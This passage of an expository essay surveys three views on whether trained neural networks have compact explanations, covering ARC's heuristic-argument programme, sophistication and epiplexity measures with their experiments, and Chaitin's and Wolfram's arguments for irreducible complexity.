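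Suppose we compute λ for 10,000 randomly chosen numbers and get 1 for 5,100 of them and −1 for 4,900. The values add up to 200, so the sampling estimate is 200/10,000 = 0.02. This estimate assumes that the billion or so values we have not computed resemble those we have.

A *mechanistic* estimate does not rely on that assumption. We presume instead that λ is 1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Every value we have not computed then counts as zero, and the estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. Choosing the numbers at random does not make the estimate any less mechanistic, because we drew no conclusion from them about the rest.

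If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, its true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, while the sampling estimate is typically off by 0.01. Sampling would need about a billion runs to be as accurate. But if λ were 1 for 51 per cent of all numbers, the true average would be 0.02, and only the sampling estimate would be close. ARC accepts that its estimate could fail badly in this way, but claims that the failure would then have a reason, and that an estimator given this reason as advice would get the right answer.

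Mathematicians have long known that one of the two presumptions is true, namely that the average of λ tends to zero, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem. ARC describes the other, that the values are independent, as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the primes are distributed. In 2023 Gowers gave that conjecture at least a 90 per cent chance of being true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

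The proof settles the size of the sum. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, the sum λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N) is never more than some constant times N^(1/2 + ε), in either direction. The sum of N coin flips, counted as 1 and −1, is typically about N^(1/2). So in the long run the sum of λ is hardly larger than a sum of coin flips, which is what the estimate needs. (The constant depends on ε, so this does not give a definite bound at 2³⁰.)

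The bound on the sum does not imply that the values of λ are independent, and strictly speaking they are not. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2n) = −λ(n) for every n, and λ(n) therefore determines λ(2n). The bound also does not determine how λ(n) is related to λ(n + 1). For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has an even smaller sum, but each value determines the next.

### Chebyshev's bias

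Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4 seem to be more common than those leaving remainder 1. Below 1,000 there are 87 of the first kind and 80 of the second. By a simple estimate, the two kinds should be equally common, yet among the primes up to N, the remainder-3 primes appear to be ahead for more than 99 per cent of all N, measured on a logarithmic scale.

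The reason lies in the squares of primes. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Theory suggests that the two remainders balance if we count the powers of primes along with the primes, giving each square half the weight of a prime. Since the squares all leave remainder 1, on average fewer primes must leave that remainder. The shortfall should be about half the number of odd primes up to √N. For N = 1,000 there are ten such primes, so the predicted lead for remainder 3 is five. The actual lead is seven.

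ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* cites the bias as an apparently outrageous coincidence. Mathematicians know the reason for it, but their proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof now supplies part of what was missing, since it also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes with a given remainder. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed this result too. The result limits the random-looking fluctuations in the two counts to roughly the size of √N, so they can sometimes outweigh the effect of the squares but do not usually dwarf it.

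The figure of more than 99 per cent also depends on the assumption that no combination of the heights of these functions' zeros with whole-number coefficients adds up to zero. The generalised hypothesis does not imply this.

Because one explained bias is not much evidence for a principle about all of mathematics, Christiano and colleagues looked at a sample from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument from the presumption of independence for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They also believe that mathematicians have adequately explained most of the well-studied regularities. But they made these judgements themselves, without a definition of a valid argument, and they warn against taking the percentages too seriously.

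There may also be a selection effect. Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians avoid subjects that lack the structure needed for proofs, so regularities may have reasons more often in the subjects they study than in those they avoid. But Christiano and colleagues also argue that a regularity with no explanation would fascinate researchers, who would be unlikely to forget it.

Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for an exception is the consistency of strong axiom systems, such as those of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would. Yet mathematicians believe that these systems are consistent. Set theorists can describe how the axioms might all hold together, but Christiano and colleagues cannot tell whether this is the kind of reason the principle requires.

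### From numbers to networks

ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A network's *loss* measures its average error. A trained network has a far lower loss on the training data than a network with random weights. ARC considers the low loss surprising, so it expects some structure in the trained weights to explain it.

Suppose a network with 160,000 bits of weights answers all 10,000 of its yes-or-no training questions correctly. Random guessing would do this with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But training used those questions to choose the weights, which have more than enough bits to store all the answers. By Hilton's accounting, the low loss is therefore not an outrageous coincidence, and the reason for it may be only that the network has memorised the answers.

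If a network answered 99 per cent of 2³⁰ possible inputs correctly, coin flips could match it only by a coincidence of almost a billion bits. The choice of weights can account for only 160,000 of those bits, so something about how the network computes must produce the rest.

The principle does not imply that everything in a network has a deeper reason. A network trained on text may simply store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Christiano discussed such brute facts in 2026. ARC allows an explanation to be as long as the network, so the explanation could include a list of such facts.

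ARC plans to start from estimators that are accurate for typical random networks. If a trained network's behaviour is many standard deviations from such an estimate, ARC takes this as a sign of structure that the estimate doesn't account for. ARC would then look for that structure and give it to the estimator as advice. So far it has no non-trivial example of this step that it fully understands. It thinks that good small examples would be a major success and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

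ARC has also stated the principle as a precise conjecture about logic circuits. It says in *A computational no-coincidence principle* that its confidence in its whole research programme is based partly on this conjecture.

### Attempts to formalise heuristic arguments

A computer can check a proof because logicians have defined exactly what counts as one. Nobody has done this for heuristic arguments, the informal kind that gave the twin-prime estimate. Christiano and colleagues frame the problem as finding a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Someone who disagrees with the guess can add another argument.

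They list six properties that such a program should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the parts. It should also respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and presume independence when no argument suggests a relation. In 2022 they knew of no program with all six.

Simple estimators fail quickly. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the range that a quantity has been proved to lie in. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) then each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate for each is 1/2. Exactly one of the products is 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

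A more serious candidate tracks the average of each intermediate value, step by step, through a calculation. Let z be a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The method estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0 because it treats the two factors as independent, but the true average is 1. Tracking covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together, corrects this mistake. But a large calculation has a great many pairs, so Christiano and colleagues used the arguments to determine which covariances to track. The estimator then sometimes returned a negative average for the square of a real number, although such squares are never negative.

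A valid argument can sometimes make even an ideal estimator's estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and our estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, we should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and our original estimate was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead the estimator.

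ARC researchers later proposed another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates tend to be too low whenever some known quantity X is large, it should have used X to correct them. To make this precise, they called an estimator *X-accurate* over a collection of problems if

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0,

where Y is the true answer to a problem, f(Y) is the estimate, and E is the average over the collection. This is the multiaccuracy condition from research on fairness, with mathematical problems in place of loan applicants.

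In principle, one can always accurately combine rough estimates from several arguments. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of the estimates with the smallest average squared error, and the errors of this sum are uncorrelated with each of the estimates. The researchers tested this idea on two problems and had difficulty with both.

The first problem is to find the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero, given the covariance of each pair. For four variables the answer is

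C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are already 654,729,075 terms.

Some large groups of these terms are easy to add up. For example, if we only allow pairs within the first four variables, within the next four, and so on, the sum is a product of short sums like the one above. One such partial sum can therefore serve as an argument. To combine two partial sums by regression, we need to know how many terms they share so that we don't count those terms twice. The researchers proved that an efficient way to compute the regression weights would also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem that has no efficient algorithm unless P equals NP. Estimating the overlap by sampling can require exponentially many samples. The researchers conjecture that no efficient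 and accurate method exists, but they have not proved it.

The second problem concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Computing it for large matrices is extremely hard, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates. In the 2 × 2 case they are:

- from the row sums, R = (a + b)(c + d)/2
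- from the column sums, S = (a + c)(b + d)/2
- from the total, T = (a + b + c + d)²/8

If the entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, regression combines R, S and T into 0.8(R + S) − 0.4T. When a = 10 and the other entries are zero, R and S are zero, T is 12.5, and the combined estimate is −5. But the permanent is 0, and a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

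The estimates can also be combined as RS/T, which follows from one more use of the presumption of independence. This estimator gives the correct answer in this example and is never negative for a matrix without negative entries. But it is not accurate, in the technical sense, over any natural collection of matrices, because it multiplies the estimates while accuracy is a condition on sums. Requiring accuracy would therefore exclude a sensible estimator and favour one that can return impossible values. The researchers abandoned accuracy as a way to formalise unpredictable errors and left open what should replace it.

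## The view that structure depends on the observer's computing power

On the second view, how much structure something has depends on the observer's computing power. By contrast, if every improbable regularity has a reason, that reason exists whether or not anyone has time to find it. To make the second view precise, researchers first needed a measure that, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, does not give pure noise the highest score.

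Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, compare a string of n coin flips with a string of 2ⁿ − 1 bits that records, for every program shorter than n bits, whether it ever halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, so the second string holds a lot of information that is hard to obtain. Yet its Kolmogorov complexity is also only about n. We can state how many of the programs halt in n bits, then run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, at which point we know the rest never will.

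### Sophistication

Kolmogorov proposed dividing the shortest description of a string into one part for its regularities and another for everything else. Moshe Koppel called the length of the first part *sophistication*, and Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified his definition for finite strings. We describe a string x by a program p and some data d, such that p prints x when given d. The description must meet two conditions:

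- p halts on every possible d, not just on this one
- the lengths of p and d add up to at most K(x) + c, where c is a small allowance

The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that qualifies. For a million coin flips, p can be "print d", which is very short. For a million alternating zeros and ones, p is a short loop and d is empty. For 500,000 coin flips with each result written twice, p is "print every bit of d twice". All three strings have low sophistication, although their Kolmogorov complexities are about a million bits, almost nothing and about half a million bits, respectively.

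Sophistication is uncomputable because the second condition involves K(x), which is uncomputable. A theorem of Gregory Chaitin also implies that no one can prove that a particular string has high sophistication. Suppose a program searches all possible proofs until it finds one that some string has complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log L bits to specify L. If L is larger than this total, the program has printed a string whose complexity is supposedly greater than the program's length, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit on provable complexity is typically no more than a few thousand bits. A string's complexity is at least its sophistication, give or take a constant, so the same limit applies to proofs of high sophistication.

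Highly sophisticated strings, such as the record of halting programs, exist but are of little practical interest. Let p be an interpreter that runs d as a program for at most 10¹⁰⁰ steps and prints 0 if d has not halted by then. This p halts on every d. If the shortest program for x finishes within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, we can use that program as d, and the description qualifies if the allowance c is at least the length of the interpreter. Every string whose shortest program a computer could ever run therefore has low sophistication.

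Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious fix, replacing K(x) with time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, makes the problem worse. The interpreter with a timer then works for every string, so sophistication never exceeds a constant.

Sophistication also depends heavily on the allowance c. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, a small increase in c lowers it by at least three quarters of the string's length.

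The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for a version of sophistication that would be high only while milk is partly mixed into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before the milk is stirred in, and easy again once the two have mixed completely, since the arrangement is then just random. In between, the milk forms tendrils. Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that ordinary sophistication stays low throughout, because the state of a deterministic system is determined by its starting state, the law of motion and the elapsed time t, and t takes only about log t bits to write.

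Aaronson's version is the length of the shortest program that quickly produces random samples from some set containing x. The set must be one for which no equally fast program, given such samples, can describe x in noticeably fewer bits than it takes to pick out a random member. "Quickly" means in about n log n steps for a string of n bits. If the sampling program had no time limit, the log t description would still work, and if the describing program had none, the measure would probably keep rising after the milk had mixed. Aaronson conjectured, without proof, that this quantity rises and then falls as the liquids mix. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, later simulated the mixing on a grid, using the Kolmogorov complexity of a coarse-grained picture of the cup as their measure.

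### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a definition that applies to a source of data instead of a single string. Let X be a random string from the source. In machine learning, X is usually an entire data set. A candidate model is a program P that, within T steps, can compute the probability it assigns to any given string and can also draw a random string with those probabilities. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimises

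|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the source. The second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with a code based on P. At the minimum, the two terms have separate names:

- *epiplexity*, S = |P*|
- *time-bounded entropy*, H = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

For example, suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss. One designed for the biased coin uses about 0.47 bits per toss on average but is, say, 30 bits longer. For ten tosses it would save only about 5 bits, so the fair-coin program gives a shorter total description. For 1,000 tosses it saves about 530, and the bias becomes part of the epiplexity. More data can justify a longer model, so epiplexity typically grows with the size of the data set.

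Now take a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The measures compare as follows.

| Measure, in bits | A million coin flips | Output of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1,000,000 | 256 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of a typical string | about 1,000,000 | about 256 plus a constant |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |
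| Epiplexity | a small constant | a small constant |

The first two rows reflect that the seed determines the generator's entire output. An observer with limited computing time cannot use this, so the generator is as random as the coin in the last two rows.

The theorem behind the last two rows concerns a generator with n output bits. If ε is the largest advantage any efficient test has in distinguishing the output from coin flips, then the output's time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε.

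The proof turns any good model into a test. Suppose P is an efficient program that saves many bits on the generator's output. For each whole number t, the test flags every string on which P saves at least t bits, meaning that P gives it a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings qualify, and the test flags a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. It can therefore flag the generator's output with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε. Adding this up over all t shows that P saves at most about 2 + nε bits on average. The trivial model, which treats every string as equally likely, already achieves n bits plus a constant. A longer program would be better only if it saved more bits than its extra length added, and the possible savings are tiny, so P* must be short.

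If ε is one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit for a million-bit output. But the theorem assumes that such generators exist, and that they remain secure against tests with built-in advice, since P may contain a lot of information. Nobody has proved this. The theorem also holds only for observers whose running time is polynomial in the length of the seed. An observer with time to try all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) seeds could recognise every output, and the time-bounded entropy would fall to about 256 bits.

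Showing that some data have high epiplexity is harder. Finzi and colleagues prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that there are sources of n-bit strings whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20. Their sources output a random input together with the value of a scrambling function that depends on a hidden key. A short program can be a good model for only a tiny share of the keys, or it would break the scrambling. If there are few enough short programs, then for some key none of them is a good model. But the assumption guarantees only that each program's share is smaller than every inverse polynomial, so the argument can rule out only polynomially many programs, which means programs of about log n bits. The argument also doesn't identify the key. So the theory guarantees far less structure than researchers believe real data contain,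 and the evidence for large amounts comes from experiments.

### Measuring epiplexity from loss curves

Nobody can search through all programs for P*, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how much information the best network has learned from them. Counting the bits in its weights would greatly overestimate this for a large network trained on little data.

Their simpler method is *prequential coding*. Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first piece of data with a code based on the network's predictions, and both then train on that piece. They continue like this through the data. At the end the receiver has the data and also the trained network. If the receiver had started with the trained network, the same data would have taken fewer bits. The difference is the estimate of the information in the network:

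|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)),

where Zᵢ is the i-th piece of data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. With random data the loss never falls, so there is no area. With a trivial pattern it falls at once, and the area is small. A large area requires a fall that is both substantial and slow.

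Finzi and colleagues do not consider this method rigorous. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper bound on the shortest description, so their difference need not be an upper bound on anything. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the implied program runs within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) offers a partial remedy by proving that the difference does bound a description length of the trained weights. But that length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce, so it is still not the program length used in the definition of epiplexity.

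In a stricter method, *requential coding*, a student network trains on data that a teacher network generates. Sending a sample from the teacher to someone who already has the student takes few bits if the two networks make similar predictions. The bits sent throughout training form an explicit code for the student, with a known running time. Finzi and colleagues found this method 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding. *Requential Coding* (2026) puts the arithmetic at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

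### Three cellular automata

The cleanest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, hence 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Three of them are:

- rule 15: take the left neighbour and flip it
- rule 30: flip the left neighbour if the cell or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copy it
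- rule 54: flip the cell if either neighbour is 1, and otherwise leave it alone

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later. They first ran each random starting row for 1,000 steps to get past the initial transition. The measurements are for a data set of 100 million output cells.

Rule 15 produced little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. After 48 steps the flips cancel and the row has only shifted sideways, which the networks learned quickly. With rule 30 the networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was hardly any epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the data had both random and structural content. This rule produces *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network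 can improve its predictions by learning them.

The three rules are almost equally short. All are deterministic, so the Shannon entropy of each result is zero given the starting row. The measurements show a difference that the older measures do not.

But the experiment does not show what the definition would give. A handwritten program can apply any of these rules with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, while even the smallest of the networks performs several hundred thousand operations, so the program is well within the time limit. By the definition, rules 30 and 54 should therefore both have almost no time-bounded entropy, and their epiplexity should be only the length of that program. The experiment instead measured the structure that transformers find through training. Finzi and colleagues list their restriction to one architecture and training method as a source of error. They expect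 it to have little effect on most comparisons, but here it determines the result.

Another of their experiments shows the short program coming within a network's reach. They trained networks to predict rule 54 after 64 steps, either directly or by writing out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, the direct method gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the networks grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step method suddenly became better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The likely explanation is that the network had learned to simulate the rule and no longer needed to know about gliders. Extra computing power can thus reduce the amount of structure an observer needs, although Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare with natural data. (For some processes there may be no shortcut at all, which Stephen Wolfram calls computational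 irreducibility.)

### Chess games in two orders

In Shannon's theory, the total information in a pair of objects does not depend on which we learn first. The order can matter for an observer with limited computing power. For example, two large primes and their product are easier to predict if the primes come first. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for any one-way function f that permutes the strings of n bits. For such an observer, predicting f(x) and then x takes more bits in total than predicting x and then f(x), and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n as n grows.

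One experiment tested the effect of order using games from the chess site Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but inferring the moves from the position requires some understanding of how such positions arise. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million weights, and the data set contained 5 billion characters.

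When the position came first, the data had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, meaning that the networks predicted it less accurately but learned more information from it. The difference disappeared at small computing budgets, probably because the networks had learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

The researchers then trained a 10-million-weight network of each kind further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much. This fits the idea that it had learned more about chess positions. However, its advantage may come partly from the familiar format, because each example in the judging task starts with a position and then asks for something about it, as the position-first data do, while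 the puzzles are sequences of moves. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is short. The rules, the algorithm and a random seed completely determine the trained network, so its Kolmogorov complexity is small even though it has tens of millions of weights.

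Perfect play has an even simpler description. The *minimax* method examines every possible continuation to the end of the game and assumes that both sides choose their best moves. A short program can do this, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. An observer without that much time has to rely on knowledge of openings, tactics and piece values, and AlphaZero's weights contain such knowledge. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation created this information, even though it added almost nothing to the Kolmogorov complexity.

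They did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, and they acknowledge that a network's size is weak evidence for it. They did measure a similar effect on a small scale by running rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hiding the first few cells of the starting row. To predict the result, a network had to account for the possible values of the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never does. Measured epiplexity rose as they hid more cells, up to five, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number hidden.

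ARC uses AlphaZero to suggest a form that explanations of networks could take. The short program and its seed explain everything in principle, but running them means repeating the entire training. A longer program might give the same behaviour in less time, and a still longer one in even less. A useful explanation might consist of the whole sequence of programs. This would combine the first two views, since the network's behaviour has a reason, but the useful way to state it depends on how much time one has. ARC describes this part of its research as half-baked.

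### Does more structure make data more useful?

Finzi and colleagues hope that epiplexity can help AI developers choose training data, because a network that absorbs more structure may have more to reuse on unfamiliar tasks. They compared three data sets of 5 billion tokens each and found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99 per cent of the information was random. This matches practical experience, in which training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images.

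Even in text, the structural part is small. They derive a formula for the prequential estimate from published *scaling laws*, which describe how loss falls as networks and data sets grow. For a trillion tokens of text and unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes. The time-bounded entropy is about 30 times as large. ("Unlimited" here means arbitrarily large networks of the usual kind, not arbitrary programs.)

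In August 2026, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, tested the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, which they called "largely untested". In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they trained a separate language model on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks was 0.88, but with only five data points, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99.

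Their second test is more convincing because they intervened on the data. During training, their method repeatedly chose the kinds of text with the highest predicted gain in epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best existing selection method and 42.2 with no selection. For models with 124 million weights, the figures were 39.5, 39.4 and 38.7. The method beat no selection at both sizes, but its lead over the existing method was at most half a percentage point.

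A network can also learn a great deal that is useless for its task. In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) constructed two artificial data sets. The first had a rich, regular background, and only 10 per cent of its sequences contained the clue needed for a later task. The second had a simpler background, with the clue in 95 per cent of sequences. Li's measure of learned structure was always higher for the first data set, but in two of three runs the second led to better accuracy when the background changed.

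The experiment does not directly test epiplexity, because Li's measure was essentially how low the loss fell, and very simple data can have a low loss but almost no structure. The underlying argument still applies to epiplexity, which also measures the total amount of structure regardless of its use. Finzi and colleagues accept this and say that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task.

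### What epiplexity leaves open about a single network

*TabMF* (2026), which uses epiplexity scores for tables of data, warns that the scores are specific to the observer, meaning the chosen model and procedure. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that the definition of epiplexity covers how much structure an observer could extract in principle, but not the resources needed to learn it.

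Another difficulty with using epiplexity and time-bounded entropy to judge how far a network's behaviour has a compact explanation is that they concern the prediction of individual outputs. An average can be easy to estimate even if the individual outputs are unpredictable. For example, one half is an excellent estimate of the average output of the network with a secret key. An estimate of the average from the weights can therefore succeed even when time-bounded entropy is high.

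The other difficulty is that the definition needs a random source, while a finished network is a single fixed object. Suppose we fix the seed of the 256-bit generator and consider only the string it prints. A program can now contain that seed and print the string quickly and with certainty, so the time-bounded entropy falls from about a million bits to almost nothing. It was high before only because the program had to be written without knowing the seed.

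Likewise, a program that predicts a finished network's outputs may contain all of its weights. If we set 160,000 bits of weights by coin flips, the best model of that particular network may have to include most of those bits. They would then count as epiplexity, and so as structure, even though they are noise. The sources in the existence theorem are similar, because the observer has to learn a random key. To count such weights as noise, we have to treat the network as one random draw from a family of networks, and the answer then depends on which family we choose.

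## The view that some behaviour has no compact explanation

If coin flips set a network's weights, no description of those weights can be much shorter than the weights themselves. On the most pessimistic view, much of a network's behaviour is like this too, and no account of it is substantially shorter than the network or faster to use than running it.

### True for no shorter reason

Gottfried Leibniz held that everything true is true for a reason. He also observed in 1686 that a law must be simpler than the facts it covers, because a complicated enough formula can fit any set of ink spots on a page. In *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, Chaitin uses the second idea against the first, arguing that some mathematical facts have no reason if a reason must be shorter than what it explains.

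His example is the *halting probability* Ω. Suppose a computer asks for a program one bit at a time, and we toss a coin for each bit. Ω is the probability that the resulting program eventually halts. Any particular program p of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over all programs that halt. (Each program has to mark its own end, which keeps the sum below 1.) If the only halting programs in some tiny language were 00, 010 and 01100, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32, or 0.01101 in binary. For a real programming language, Ω is also a definite number, but no program can compute all its digits.

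As Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, explains, someone who had the first N bits of Ω could find out which programs of up to N bits halt:

1. Run all programs in parallel, and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts.
2. Stop when the total reaches the number given by the first N bits of Ω.
3. Any program of up to N bits that is still running will never halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ᴺ and push the total above Ω.

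Someone who knew the first N bits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits halt, collect their outputs, and print a string that is not among them. No program of up to N bits prints that string. So a program much shorter than N bits cannot produce the first N bits of Ω, since a slightly longer program, still under N bits, could use it to print the string.

The same limit applies to proofs. A computer can derive every consequence of a set of axioms, so axioms that settle N bits of Ω amount to a program for those bits. To settle many more bits than the axioms contain, a mathematician essentially has to add the bits as new axioms. Chaitin calls these bits "true for no reason (no reason simpler than they are)".

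*interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, cites the logician Torkel Franzén, who found it unclear what "true for a reason" means here. The post suggests that each bit does have a reason, because certain programs halt and others do not. But this reason is no shorter than the bits themselves, so it does not contradict Chaitin's theorem.

A better reply is that the no-coincidence principle covers only improbable facts, and a typical bit of Ω is not one. Neither is a long list of typical bits, or of any random digits. A million zeros at the start of Ω would be an outrageous coincidence, but Chaitin's theorem rules them out because a short program in any ordinary programming language can print them. The theorem rules out every other pattern with a short program too, so Ω is about as free of outrageous coincidences as a number can be. Gowers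 also restricts his principle to "sufficiently natural" statements, and a list of a million particular bits is hardly natural.

A statement with no proof can also have a convincing argument in its favour. In 2005 the physicist Freeman Dyson gave Edge an example he believed to be true but unprovable: no power of two, written backwards, is a power of five. For example, 131072 becomes 270131, which is not a power of five. If we treat the digits of large powers as random, the expected number of exceptions above a billion is less than one billionth, and there are none between 1 and a billion. The presumption of independence therefore gives a good reason to believe the statement.

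Chaitin's theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because it depends on programs that may run forever. A network always finishes, so in principle we can prove any fact about its output table by running the network on every input. The question is whether a much shorter argument exists.

A simple, improbable fact that is true for no reason would refute the no-coincidence principle. David Matolcsi, who formerly worked at ARC, considers the Hadamard conjecture a worrying candidate. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The conjecture is that such grids exist for every size that is a multiple of 4.

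Mathematicians have constructed these grids at sizes 16 and 100. This is surprising because, if we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of grids drops below one at size 16 and is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ at size 100. Mathematicians can explain why grids exist at many individual sizes. For example, four copies of a grid, one with its signs reversed, form a grid twice as large. But Matolcsi wrote in 2025 that ARC had found no simple argument for all multiples of 4, although mathematicians overwhelmingly expected grids to exist at all these sizes. ARC was therefore committed to believing that this conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found.

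### Rules without a shortcut

Wolfram's argument is about prediction time rather than description length. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can predict its behaviour substantially faster than running it. A short program may then describe the process completely without providing a shortcut for predicting it.

Some cellular automata do have shortcuts. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Simulating a million steps from a single 1 takes about 10¹² cell updates, but one can find the value of any cell at the last step by comparing the binary digits of two numbers, each about 20 digits long. Rule 30 produces a random-looking pattern from the same start, and Wolfram believes it has no comparable shortcut. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple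 can perform computations as sophisticated as any other. He supports the principle with many examples, but it is not a theorem.

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) extends the argument to trained networks. He replaced the network with a grid of cells, each following one of two simple rules, with the choice of rules taking the place of the weights. To train the grid, he repeatedly changed one cell's rule at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. After 50,000 such changes, one grid came close to computing the function he wanted.

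In another task, the grid had to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. A person can solve this by using the second rule in a single well-chosen place. Training usually found complicated solutions instead, which differed from run to run. Wolfram could see no mechanism in most of them, and they seemed just to "happen to work".

Wolfram concludes that training selects pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit the goal, rather than building mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the wall's pattern has no explanation beyond which stones were available. He therefore expects no general explanation of how a trained network works. He also thinks that requiring training to produce understandable results would rule out much of the computation that makes it successful. He allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets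 of computational reducibility", where some features are predictable, but these need not be the features we care about.

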